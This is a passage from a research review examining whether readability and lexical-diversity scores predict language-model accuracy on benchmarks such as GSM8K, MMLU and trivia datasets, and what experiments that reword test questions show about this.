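| Fiction from Project Gutenberg | 84.1 | 74.8 | 9.3 |
| Wikipedia, arts | 85.8 | 76.9 | 8.9 |
| *Slate* magazine | 83.8 | 77.0 | 6.8 |

Children's stories had the largest gap between human and model accuracy, partly because people did so well on them. Human accuracy varies by 7.6 points between sources, and model accuracy by only 4.7. Models also did worst on children's stories, but only slightly worse than on magazine articles. Sugawara and colleagues similarly suggest that the negative correlation may arise because people make more mistakes on complex passages.

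A likely explanation for the weak correlation is that the researchers graded only the passages, not the questions. The crowd workers were told to write challenging questions, and a simple story about a birthday party can support a hard question about who invited whom. A narrow range of passages or a ceiling on accuracy is less likely to be the reason, since the passages varied widely and the models got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

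The way the workers wrote the questions had a larger effect. For half of the questions, a worker had up to three attempts to write one that another model, UnifiedQA, answered wrongly. This adversarial method lowered the eight models' accuracy by 14.2 points and human accuracy by only 3.3, which raised the average gap between them from 7.5 to 18.3 points. Both halves used passages from the same seven sources in equal numbers, so most of the change must come from the questions and answer options.

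### School maths problems

In *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) graded the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,800 school maths problems. They had four open models attempt each problem five times. The models were two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B and MetaMath-13B.

Srivatsa and Kochmar then trained classifiers to predict whether a model would solve a problem every time or never. The classifiers started from 23 features of the problem and its solution, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade, the number of each arithmetic operation and the number of facts missing from the question. On average, the grade ranked seventh in importance. The number of noun phrases ranked first. They had removed features that correlated strongly with others, so the noun-phrase count is probably a proxy for question length.

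A feature can rank high without predicting success well. The best of these classifiers was correct for 72 to 81 per cent of test problems, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct for 60 to 78 per cent. All the features together improved on this baseline by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The training gave both outcomes equal weight, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

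Srivatsa and Kochmar found a stronger relationship among problems with similar mathematics. A clustering program sorted the training problems into 100 groups by their mathematical features. In one group of 51 problems, the grade and the success rate had a correlation of −0.51, so problems that were harder to read tended to have lower success rates.

Srivatsa and Kochmar selected this group as one of four notable ones, so its correlation of −0.51 probably exaggerates the usual relationship. If grade and success were unrelated, the most negative correlation among 100 groups of this size would typically be about −0.35, well short of the published figure. However, with nine linguistic features to test in each group, there were 900 possible correlations, and at least one as strong as −0.51 would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The average correlation across all 100 groups would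 be better evidence.

Even if the relationship in this group is real, it may come from length, since problems matched on their mathematics can still differ in length. In another of the four groups, the correlation between a problem's word count and success was −0.43.

Grades in GSM8K also fall in a narrow range, with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The average problem has 46 words, so each extra syllable adds about a quarter of a grade. If a name occurs three times in such a problem, changing it from "Ann" to "Elizabeth" adds 2.3 grades, almost one standard deviation, without affecting the mathematics. Much of the variation in grade may therefore come from details such as the length of a name.

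The four models had average success rates of 36 to 64 per cent on the test problems, so there was no ceiling effect. Those models have long been superseded, and current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, which would leave few errors to correlate with the scores.

### Financial exam questions

Yao and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, on 1,560 financial exam questions at three levels. They also compared the Flesch Reading Ease of questions the models answered correctly and incorrectly. The median readability scores of the two groups were nearly equal. They conclude that plainly worded questions are no easier for these models and that simplifying the wording is unlikely to improve accuracy.

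They do not report a statistical test, and some of the groups are small. Without reference material, o1 answered only about 140 questions wrongly. If Reading Ease has a standard deviation of 20 points, the median of 140 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the comparison could miss a real difference of three or four points. Medians are also little affected by the few very dense questions, where wording might matter most. Most of these questions are at Level I, where o1 was close to the maximum score, with 94.8 per cent correct and 47 errors.

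Exam level may also confound the results. Level II questions are about 15 times as long as Level I questions, because most of them come with a case description. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.6 per cent at Level I to 59.6 per cent at Level II. Comparing right and wrong answers within each level would help to separate the effect of reading ease from the effects of length and content.

### Trivia and the plausibility of wrong answers

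*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares readability formulas with a measure designed for language models. The measure treats a question as difficult if many wrong answers seem about equally plausible.

To compute it, a language model lists up to 20 wrong answers and rates the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. A program lowers the ratings of answers with popular Wikipedia pages, since models tend to favour well-known names. It then converts the ratings to shares of their total and calculates:

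difficulty = −(sum over all wrong answers of p × log₂ p) / log₂ N

Here p is one answer's share of the total and N is the number of wrong answers. Four equally plausible answers give the maximum score of 1. If one answer has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, the score is 0.12.

Mozafari and colleagues found that this score predicted difficulty better than the average plausibility of the wrong answers did. However, four equally implausible answers would also score 1, which seems wrong for a measure of difficulty.

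The study used each measure to split 2,000 questions from each of four datasets into an easier and a harder half. The table shows how much better ten models did on the supposedly easier half, in standard deviations of accuracy between models. A negative number means the models did better on the supposedly harder half. The Gunning Fog index is another readability grade, based on sentence length and the share of long words.

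| Measure | MuSiQue | QASC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | −0.54 | 0.15 | −0.42 | −0.27 |
| Gunning Fog index | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Difficulty rating by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Uncertainty of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Plausibility of wrong answers | 1.09 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

On three of the four datasets, questions with higher Flesch-Kincaid grades were easier for the models. Plausibility was the best predictor on all four. The model that rated plausibility was given the correct answer, but even without it the method beat the alternatives, with values from 0.51 to 0.83. Mozafari and colleagues searched for their method's best settings, which would exaggerate its advantage if they used the same questions for the search and the test.

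Another test grouped questions by how many of the ten models answered them correctly, then correlated that number with each group's average score. A good measure of difficulty should give a strongly negative correlation. Plausibility gave correlations from −0.62 to −0.96. The Flesch-Kincaid grade gave positive correlations on all four datasets, from 0.19 to 0.64, although with only 11 groups, the 0.64 is the only one that is statistically significant.

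These correlations are much larger than the −0.08 for reading passages partly because averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. With 2,000 questions in 11 equal groups, a correlation of 0.05 across individual questions would become about 0.56 across group averages, and −0.15 would become about −0.90. The grade results are therefore compatible with almost no relationship across individual questions. Plausibility is clearly the better predictor, but it may still poorly predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

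### Lexical diversity as a predictor

Few researchers seem to have tested whether lexical diversity predicts accuracy. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) did so for MTLD in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*. They gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures and asked about 115 features of each ritual, such as its purpose and whether people danced.

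The models answered the same questions about every text, so differences between questions could not distort the comparison. The texts varied widely, with MTLD ranging from 22.5 to 134.8 and the Gunning Fog index from 6.4 to 19.9. The best model's average score was only 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was no ceiling effect.

Neither MTLD nor the Gunning Fog index significantly predicted accuracy. Accuracy was slightly lower on longer texts, after controlling for each text's region and publication year. Adding all the text properties raised the share of variation explained from 36.5 to 38.6 per cent. A weak relationship is still possible, but a sample of 567 texts would usually be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12.

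*Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger association, but it studied prompts rather than test items. It compared 14 prompting techniques on ten software tasks, such as fixing bugs and translating code, using four models. The prompts' MATTR correlated with performance at 0.44. Their Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated with performance at −0.30 on code-understanding tasks and 0.30 on code-generation tasks.

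Each data point in these correlations is an average over all the prompts for one technique on one task, and the techniques differ in much more than wording. One of the most successful adds solved examples similar to the problem, which change the prompt's MATTR but also give the model useful information. Prompt length also varied, and in code generation it correlated with performance at −0.32.

The tasks also have different scoring scales. The best technique scored about 4 on summarising code and 70 on producing altered versions of a program. Unless Santana Junior and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlations could partly reflect which tasks had more varied prompts. Even if they did, the results cannot show which problems are harder, because the problems stayed the same while the prompts changed.

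Few studies seem to have tested whether TTR or the unique-bigram ratio predicts accuracy on individual items. A test of TTR would need to control for length, because short items have high TTRs. If models made more errors on long items, a low TTR would appear to predict errors even if repetition had no effect.

### Why the results differ

Whether accuracy rises or falls with reading grade may depend on what the extra words contribute. A longer sentence often adds another quantity or condition to a maths problem, but a clue to a trivia question. "Which river flows through Vienna?" has a grade of 5.2, while "Which river flows through Vienna, Budapest and Belgrade?" has a grade of 8.2. The longer question is arguably easier, because it rules out the small river Wien and leaves only the Danube.

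Watson and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They had a language model label each question for 17 features known to affect human readers, then estimated how each feature changed the odds of a higher error rate. A lack of specific detail multiplied the odds by 2.4, complex clauses by 1.8 and rare words by only 1.1.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade combines these effects. Added detail and complex clauses both tend to lengthen sentences and raise the grade, but detail should reduce errors while complex clauses should increase them. Rare words also raise the grade when they are long, but have little effect on errors. The balance of these features could easily differ between datasets, which would explain why the correlation changes sign.

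The correlations differ in size mostly because researchers calculated them differently. The studies of reading passages and ritual descriptions analysed hundreds or thousands of individual texts over a wide range and found almost no relationship. The larger correlations come from averages over many questions or prompts, or from one selected group of 51 maths problems.

### Better predictors of item difficulty

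In some of these studies, the kind of reasoning a question requires is more informative than the scores. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 980 of their questions by type of reasoning. Questions about numbers, place or time, and logical arguments were more common among those with a large gap between human and model accuracy. Human accuracy was not significantly lower for any type, so these kinds of reasoning were a particular weakness of the models.

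In the GSM8K study, measures of the number and variety of arithmetic operations ranked above the Flesch-Kincaid grade. The number of outside facts needed to solve a problem ranked just below it, perhaps because school maths problems rarely need more than one or two, such as the number of cents in a dollar. For the larger Llama 2 and MetaMath, however, the best classifiers used linguistic features, alone or together with mathematical ones.

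The knowledge a question requires matters more in other benchmarks. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) compares models with human players on Japanese quiz questions. The models were much less accurate when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while human accuracy hardly changed. A readability formula applied to the question cannot detect this, because the score does not depend on the answer.

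Yao and colleagues also classified the models' errors by cause. Even with extracts from the official curriculum, missing or mistaken knowledge accounted for 47 per cent of errors across the three models, and faulty reasoning for 30 per cent. At Level I, however, where the questions are short, reasoning errors outnumbered knowledge errors by 142 to 93. Providing the extracts raised o1's accuracy from 79.1 to 87.7 per cent at Level III but made no difference at Level I, which also suggests that missing knowledge caused more of the difficulty at Level III.

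Accuracy can also depend on the form of the answer. In the study by Goodall and colleagues, the odds of correctly detecting a feature of a ritual were 90 per cent lower when models had to choose between several options instead of answering yes or no. For features that were present, differences between models and texts explained about 4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding properties of the task raised this to 22 per cent. Models also did better on features that two human coders agreed on more often.

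Studies of difficulty for students have found similar results. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used 440 linguistic features to classify items from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. The best classifier classified 61 per cent of the items correctly, compared with just over a third for always guessing the most common level. Wording therefore helped to predict difficulty, although half of the features came from explanations of the answers, which students do not see during the test.

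Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 263 maths exam items that reached 81 per cent with only eight features, including the number of reasoning steps and the knowledge required. The subjects differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues conclude that difficulty "is not a mere textual property", because it also depends on the test-takers' ability.

Most of these predictors take more work than a readability formula. Counting reasoning steps requires a worked solution, and identifying the necessary knowledge requires an expert or a model. Asking a model to rate the difficulty is easy but unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 at its default setting rated none of the hard items as hard and 57 per cent of them as easy. Benchmark authors usually run several models on every item, so they can report each item's error rate instead of predicting it from the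 text.

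## Experiments that reword test questions

A correlation between reading grade and accuracy may come from subject matter, length or anything else that varies between items. Researchers can rule these out by giving the same models two wordings of each item. If the task and the correct answer stay the same, any change in accuracy must come from the wording or from chance. A rewrite usually changes several features of the wording at once, so researchers still have to find out which one matters.

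### Paraphrases of standard benchmarks

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions, and kept the answer options and their order the same.

Depending on the benchmark, models gave the same answer to all six versions of about 70 to 85 per cent of questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. For each model, Lunardi and colleagues drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions and compared the model's original score with the middle half of its scores on the mixtures. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one.

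These counts are weak evidence of how far accuracy fell. Accuracy on thousands of questions varies by only a fraction of a point between random mixtures, so even a tiny fall would count. Average accuracy was 54 per cent on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions it was 59 per cent if benchmarks are weighted equally, or 55 per cent if questions are weighted equally. The average fall could therefore be anywhere from about one to five points, depending on how the researchers calculated the 54 per cent.

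Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the models. Kendall's tau between the original and paraphrased rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark, which means that at least 95 per cent of pairs of models kept their order. The ranking was stable partly because the models differed widely in ability, with average accuracy ranging from 24 per cent, about the level of guessing, to 87 per cent. Models with nearly equal scores could still change places.

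Lunardi and colleagues did not measure the readability or lexical diversity of the original or paraphrased questions, so they cannot link the falls to either. They also checked only indirectly whether the paraphrases kept the same meaning. Models gave more distinct answers as the researchers added versions of a question, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that the paraphrases added variety while preserving meaning. But adding versions can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would increase it too.

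The researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way, which may have changed some questions. Many multiple-choice questions are fragments that the answer options finish, so a completed version may no longer fit its options. The researchers leave manual checks to future work.

### Reworded maths problems and model strength

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, kept the numbers and answers of 130 high-school maths problems fixed. Two language models wrote four new versions of each problem, with different names, variables and stories, and the researchers checked them by hand. Accuracy fell for 28 of the 34 models tested, and the average change was −2.5 percentage points. The table groups the published results by number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, which are a rough guide to its size:

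| Model size | Models | Average accuracy on originals | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion parameters | 5 | 57% | −4.7 |
| 4 to 8 billion | 13 | 67% | −2.1 |
| 14 to 15 billion | 4 | 75% | −1.7 |
| 30 to 71 billion | 7 | 82% | −2.3 |
| Undisclosed (closed models) | 5 | 88% | −2.1 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 11.5 percentage points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Above two billion parameters, model size made little difference to the drop on average, but the scores of the two most accurate models barely changed. GPT-5 lost 0.8 points, equivalent to one of the 130 original problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2.

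Kirtane and colleagues report no reading grades, and their rewriting changed more than the wording. One lottery problem grew from 72 words to about 105 and gained a formula. The researchers chose this type of rewriting partly because strong models did worst on it in a preliminary test of a single problem, which made lower scores more likely.

At least one published variant also changes the answer. In the original problem, two dog walkers have 16 and 12 dogs. The problem asks for the x at which the ratio of their pay would be the same whether the first walker took on 4x additional dogs or x of the second walker's dogs moved to the first. The answer is 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, some of which he might give to Alice. The answer key still gives 5, but a signed copy is not necessarily a first edition. If Alice still has 16 first editions after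 the gift, the answer is 8, and a model that reads the problem literally is marked wrong.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 primary-school maths problems and on versions with different names or numbers. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on the altered versions. Changing the numbers also changes the arithmetic, so the wording may not account for the whole drop.

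### Simplifying the questions that models got wrong

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, tried to make maths questions easier. They took the questions that each of five models had answered wrongly and had a language model rewrite them to match the sentence structure of questions answered correctly. The table shows the results for two of their four datasets, with the share of wrong answers corrected calculated from the published figures:

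| Model | GSM8K accuracy before | Gain (points) | Wrong answers corrected | SVAMP accuracy before | Gain (points) | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-7B | 24.0% | 11.7 | 15% | 44.4% | 11.9 | 21% |
| Gemma-7B | 37.8% | 8.3 | 13% | 61.7% | 7.1 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 11.4 | 22% | 63.3% | 8.3 | 23% |
| LLaMA-8B | 75.4% | 7.8 | 32% | 79.9% | 4.0 | 20% |
| Qwen-7B | 84.5% | 4.3 | 28% | 92.4% | 1.4 | 19% |

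The weaker models generally gained more points, but they also had more wrong answers to correct. On SVAMP, rewriting corrected about a fifth of each model's wrong answers. On GSM8K, it corrected a larger share for the two strongest models.

This design could not detect a fall in accuracy, because Williamson and colleagues never retested the questions that models had answered correctly. Any rewording turns some wrong answers into right ones by chance. In the Claude Haiku test, 1.8 per cent of problems went from right to wrong, and accuracy fell by a net 1.3 points. If the 1.8 per cent is a share of all 1,000 problems, 18 went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Retesting only the problems answered wrongly would have found just those five, making the change look beneficial.

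The rewriting probably also shortened many questions. Williamson and colleagues measure syntactic complexity with a score that includes the number of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, without adjusting for length. For "Melissa brushes 12 horses on Monday", this count adds 5 to the score, while the term for distances between related words adds 0.2. A lower score therefore mostly means fewer content words. For example, one original problem opens with a boy spending time at the beach, while the rewritten version opens with the dimensions of a sandcastle.

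Srivatsa and Kochmar, who correlated reading grade with accuracy on GSM8K, show one modified question, which Llama 2 answered correctly after they added that a dollar is 100 cents. The addition supplied a fact as well as changing the wording. They say that paraphrases with chosen linguistic features are still needed.

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a randomised study in which 4,563 participants answered multiple-choice questions about either an original text or a simplified one. Simplification raised accuracy from 44.3 to 48.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.3 points for the gain. The three questions with the largest gains, of 28 to 38 points, all concerned medical research. The study does not show whether models would benefit from the same simplifications.

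### Three reading grades in VESSI

*VESSI* compares prompts at different reading grades. It asked four vision-language models, which take images and text as input, whether frames from surveillance videos showed particular crimes. For fighting, the easy prompt (grade 1.47) was "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The medium prompt (6.28) asked whether the frame showed something that "could be interpreted as an instance of fighting". The hard prompt (11.09) asked whether a human observer could "reasonably conclude" that the frame showed "fighting-like behavior or consequences".

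The hard prompt is harder to read than the easy one, but it also poses a different question. If a frame shows an injured man on the ground after a fight, the correct answer is no to the easy prompt and yes to the hard one. The hard prompt also requires the model to judge what someone else could infer. "Does this photographic image contain individuals fighting?" has a grade of 15.8 but is still a direct question. Comparing that prompt with the easy one would better isolate the effect of grade.

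*VESSI* reports accuracy for an individual prompt in only one case, that of the model LLaVA on the medium prompt. LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80 per cent of the 5,909 hand-labelled frames. It identified only 17 per cent of the frames that showed the crime, compared with an average of 53 per cent on the other two prompts. The phrase "could be interpreted" may have encouraged uncertain answers, so this result is not good evidence that reading grade had an effect.

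### Familiarity with the original wording

A model may do worse on a paraphrase because it saw the original question during training. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this explanation because scores fell for more models on older benchmarks. However, the correlation with release date was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and not statistically significant.

The results of Kirtane and colleagues suggest the opposite. Half of their problems came from MATH, a widely used benchmark, and half were other competition problems collected online. Across the 34 models, scores fell by an average of 1.5 points on the MATH problems and 3.5 on the others. If memorised wording were the main cause, the fall should probably have been larger on MATH. But the other problems were also public, and more than half concerned counting and probability, compared with 9 per cent of the MATH problems.

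Wording can also be unfamiliar to a model that has not memorised another version of the text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) reports perplexity and accuracy for paraphrased task instructions. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, ordinary paraphrasing raised perplexity from 16 to 78 and lowered accuracy from 62 to 39 per cent. Paraphrases designed to be predictable had a perplexity of 15 and led to an accuracy of 64 per cent. On film reviews, however, ordinary paraphrasing raised both perplexity, from 16 to 22, and accuracy, from 84 to 87 per cent.

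Rewriting questions to a higher reading grade often introduces rarer words, which may also raise perplexity. Reporting perplexity for every version would help separate the effect of reading grade from that of perplexity. It would also help to write both the simple and the complex version from scratch and compare them with each other, so that neither benefits from memorised wording.

### Designing a sound experiment

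The following invented pair shows that a question's grade can change without a change in its length:

> Tom has 12 pens. He gives 5 pens to Ann. How many pens does he have left?

> If Tom, possessing 12 pens, transfers 5 pens to Ann, what quantity of pens will Tom retain?

Both versions have 17 words, 14 types and the same answer, but their readability grades are −0.9 and 7.0. Longer sentences account for 4.4 grades of the difference and longer words for the other 3.5. A researcher who wants to know which matters also needs a version that changes only sentence length and one that changes only word length.

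Other checks concern the whole set of questions:

- People who have not seen the original should solve each version, to confirm that the answer is the same. Asking them only whether two versions look equivalent could miss errors like the one about the signed books.
- Each item needs several simple and several complex versions, because a single paraphrase may contain an accidental clue or ambiguity.
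- Models should answer every version of every item, including items they first answered correctly, and repeat some unchanged items to show how much answers vary by chance.

The number of items matters most for strong models, whose answers rarely change. If 23 in every 1,000 answers change, as the Claude Haiku figures suggest, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.5 points with 1,000 items. With 130 items it is 1.3 points, so a real fall of one point would be hard to detect.

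### Reading grade and lexical diversity as causes

None of these experiments compares accuracy at different reading grades while keeping meaning and length fixed. They show that rewording can change scores, but not that a higher reading grade causes errors. Yao and colleagues doubted that simpler wording would help models on financial exams but did not test simplified questions.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, studied rewording on a larger scale, but they reworded the instructions for 120 tasks rather than the test items. They applied 26 kinds of change, such as replacing words or altering grammar, and tested five models. The potential median gain was up to 5.5 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 and up to 2.8 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

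One successful change replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". This raised the reading grade level from 5.7 to 13.1, but it also told the model which answers to choose from. Added information can therefore outweigh any effect of harder wording.

Wahle and colleagues also tested whether performance was related to changes in prompt length, word order or vocabulary, and found correlations close to zero. Their vocabulary measure is the share of words that the original and the paraphrase do not share. This differs from lexical diversity, which stays the same when a new word replaces an old one throughout. They computed MTLD only on the models' answers.

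None of the experiments here varies only the lexical diversity of test questions, though this is possible on a small scale. For example, replacing both uses of "he" with "Tom" in the simple question about pens lowers the TTR from 0.82 to 0.76 without changing the length, syllable count or grade. Even this change may affect the task slightly, because a model no longer has to work out who "he" refers to.
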